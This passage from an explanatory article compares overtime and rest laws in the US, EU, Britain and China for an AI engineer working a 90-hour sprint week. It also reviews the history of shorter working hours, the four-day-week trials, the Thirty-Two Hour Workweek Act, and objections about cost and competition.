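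Companies can also apply for permission to put senior managers, sales staff and others whose time is hard to measure on flexible hours, which fall outside the standard rules. A lab might seek this for some researchers, but it couldn't simply declare all its engineers exempt.

### One sprint under each set of rules

A hypothetical software engineer works 90 hours in one week, 15 hours a day for six days, and then 45 hours a week for the next 16 weeks. The table compares the legal position and the minimum pay for the 90-hour week, expressed as hours of normal pay. The EU and British rows assume that no exception applies, and the Chinese row assumes standard hours and no time off in place of overtime pay.

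| Place and status | Is the sprint week legal? | Minimum pay for the week |
|---|---|---|
| US, exempt | Yes | Normal salary |
| US outside California, not exempt | Yes | 115 hours |
| California, not exempt | Yes | 124 hours |
| EU | No, only nine hours of rest between days | Depends on national law and contract |
| Britain, with opt-out | No, for the same reason | Depends on contract |
| China | No, far too much overtime | 122.5 hours |

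The Californian total consists of 40 hours at the normal rate, 32 at time and a half and 18 at double pay. In China, the engineer would get time and a half for 35 hours of overtime on working days and double pay for all 15 hours on the rest day.

The EU limit on average weekly hours would not by itself make this sprint illegal. Over 17 weeks the engineer averages (90 + 16 × 45) ÷ 17 = 47.6 hours, just under the 48-hour limit. Replacing another 45-hour week with a 90-hour one would raise the average to 50.3. If the engineer worked 90 hours a week for seven weeks, they could work only about 19 hours a week in the other ten without exceeding the limit.

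### Keynes and the long fall in hours

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes forecast a 15-hour week and expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times as high within a century. Incomes in the United States and Britain have already risen by about that much, but the working week is still far longer than he forecast.

The essay suggests one reason. Keynes divided human needs into those people feel regardless of what others have, and those they feel only because satisfying them makes them feel superior to others. The second kind, he wrote, "may indeed be insatiable", which is close to one of Altman's reasons for doubting that AI will bring mass leisure. But Keynes thought people might soon satisfy the first kind, and would then prefer to devote their energy to non-economic purposes.

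Still, hours fell substantially before 1930 and kept falling afterwards. Full-time American production workers averaged about 62 hours a week in 1870, 58 in 1913 and 48 in 1929, according to figures compiled by the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns. People now also spend more of their lives in education and retirement, so the fall in weekly hours understates how much free time they have gained.

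Rising income must explain much of the decline in working hours. People in poor countries still work longer hours on average than people in rich ones, which fits the income effect. But income alone doesn't easily explain the timing. The American work week fell by about four hours in the 43 years to 1913, then by about ten in the next 16. That second period included labour shortages during the First World War, a wave of strikes, and new laws and agreements for an eight-hour day.

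Law was only one cause of shorter working hours. In 1919, the International Labour Organization's first convention set a 48-hour week for industry, but the United States never ratified it. American factory hours still fell to about 48 a week by 1929, nine years before Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act. The act's main effect was probably to spread shorter hours to employers that had held out and to stop hours from rising again.

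The gap in working hours between Europe and the United States is more recent evidence. German workers put in several hundred fewer hours a year than Americans, partly because more of them work part-time. Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that Europe's higher taxes explained most of the gap between Europe and the United States, since they reduce the reward for an extra hour of work. Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote replied in 2005 that unions and labour regulation mattered more. Either way, Europeans took more of their economic growth as time off, and technology did not force them to.

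AI engineers have high incomes, but few belong to unions, and American overtime law doesn't cover most of them. If high income alone shortened working hours, these engineers, who are some of the best-paid employees in history, should have unusually short weeks.

### What the four-day week trials found

Iceland ran one of the best-known trials of shorter hours between 2015 and 2019. About 2,500 public employees, more than 1% of the country's workforce, went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36 with no loss of pay. Most participants worked slightly shorter days or took occasional time off, though news reports often called this a four-day week. Services mostly held up, and unions then negotiated shorter hours, or the right to them, for most of the workforce. Some shift-based services, particularly in healthcare, needed extra staff.

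Britain's largest trial of a shorter working week, from June to December 2022, was closer to what OpenAI suggested employers try. It involved 61 organisations and about 2,900 employees, who kept their full pay. Actual working time fell from about 38 hours a week to 34, so many people didn't gain a full day off. In a survey, 71% of employees had lower burnout at the end than at the start. After the trial, 56 of the organisations kept the shorter week, and 54 still had it a year later.

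Its evidence on output is weaker. Revenue rose by an average of 1.4% during the trial, but only 23 organisations supplied the figures. Prices in Britain were rising fast in 2022, so their revenue may well have fallen after inflation. Revenue is also a poor measure of six months' work at a company whose customers sign year-long contracts.

The strongest study so far is *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*, which Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025. It covered 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries, including the United States and Britain. Before each six-month trial, organisations spent about two months cutting unnecessary meetings and other low-value work. Fan and colleagues also surveyed 285 employees at 12 organisations that did not change their hours.

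Burnout fell, and job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved, while the comparison group showed no such changes. People whose own week shrank by eight hours or more improved the most. This makes it more likely that the shorter hours caused the improvement, since company-wide excitement would have affected everyone there. Part of the improvement came from people sleeping better, being less tired and feeling more able to do their jobs.

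But the organisations volunteered, and the researchers didn't choose at random which ones would shorten their week. Managers who sign up for such a trial probably think their company has time to spare. The comparison group was also small. And the employees rated their own health and ability to work, knowing that the trial might decide whether they kept their day off. That gave them a reason to report good results, even if most answered honestly.

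The trials are therefore fairly good evidence that a shorter week makes people feel better, and that many willing employers can manage one. They are much weaker evidence that output would not fall if a government required a shorter week everywhere. Participants also started from weeks of about 40 hours, far shorter than those reported at AI labs.

### The 32-hour bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act in March 2024. It would have lowered the federal overtime threshold from 40 hours to 32 over four years and barred employers from cutting weekly pay in response. It would also have required time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after 12, much like California's rules.

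A Senate committee held a hearing, but the bill never came to a vote and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Sanders has continued to call for a 32-hour week, including as a response to AI. The federal threshold is still 40 hours.

The bill would have done little for most people who build AI. It would have lowered the weekly overtime threshold from 40 hours to 32 but left the exemptions in place, so an exempt engineer working 90 hours would still have received no overtime pay. It would mainly have helped hourly workers, many of whom have jobs where AI has saved less time.

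### Cost and competition

The most common objection is cost. Bill Cassidy, then the senior Republican on the committee, argued that small businesses already short of workers would have to hire more people to cover the lost hours. Paying the same weekly wage for 32 hours instead of 40 raises the cost of each hour by 25%. If people became 10% more productive per hour, the labour cost per unit of output would still rise by about 14% (1.25 ÷ 1.10). A software company might recover some of that through lower staff turnover, but a care home that needs someone on duty all night would find this much harder.

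Evidence from compulsory cuts in hours is mixed. France reduced its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, and Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz estimated that between 2% and 4% of the affected workers lost their jobs as a result. Portugal cut its week from 44 hours to 40 in 1996, and Pedro Raposo and Jan van Ours found that fewer of the affected workers lost or left their jobs, while monthly earnings stayed about the same. Neither cut was as large as eight hours, so a gradual change would be safer than a sudden one.

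The other main objection is foreign competition. A law would bind every employer in a country, but rivals abroad could still work longer hours. American labs would probably point to China, although Chinese law already forbids the schedules they would worry about, and DeepSeek's founder says his staff generally don't work overtime.

Ending the overtime exemption for AI engineers might not shorten their sprints much either. An engineer on $400,000 a year earns about $192 an hour over a 40-hour week. Time and a half for 50 extra hours would add roughly $14,400 to the cost of a 90-hour week. For a team of 17 over seven weeks, the size and length of the Codex sprint, that would total about $1.7 million. A company racing to release a major product would probably pay that readily, but a rule requiring 11 hours of rest a day would force it to change the schedule.
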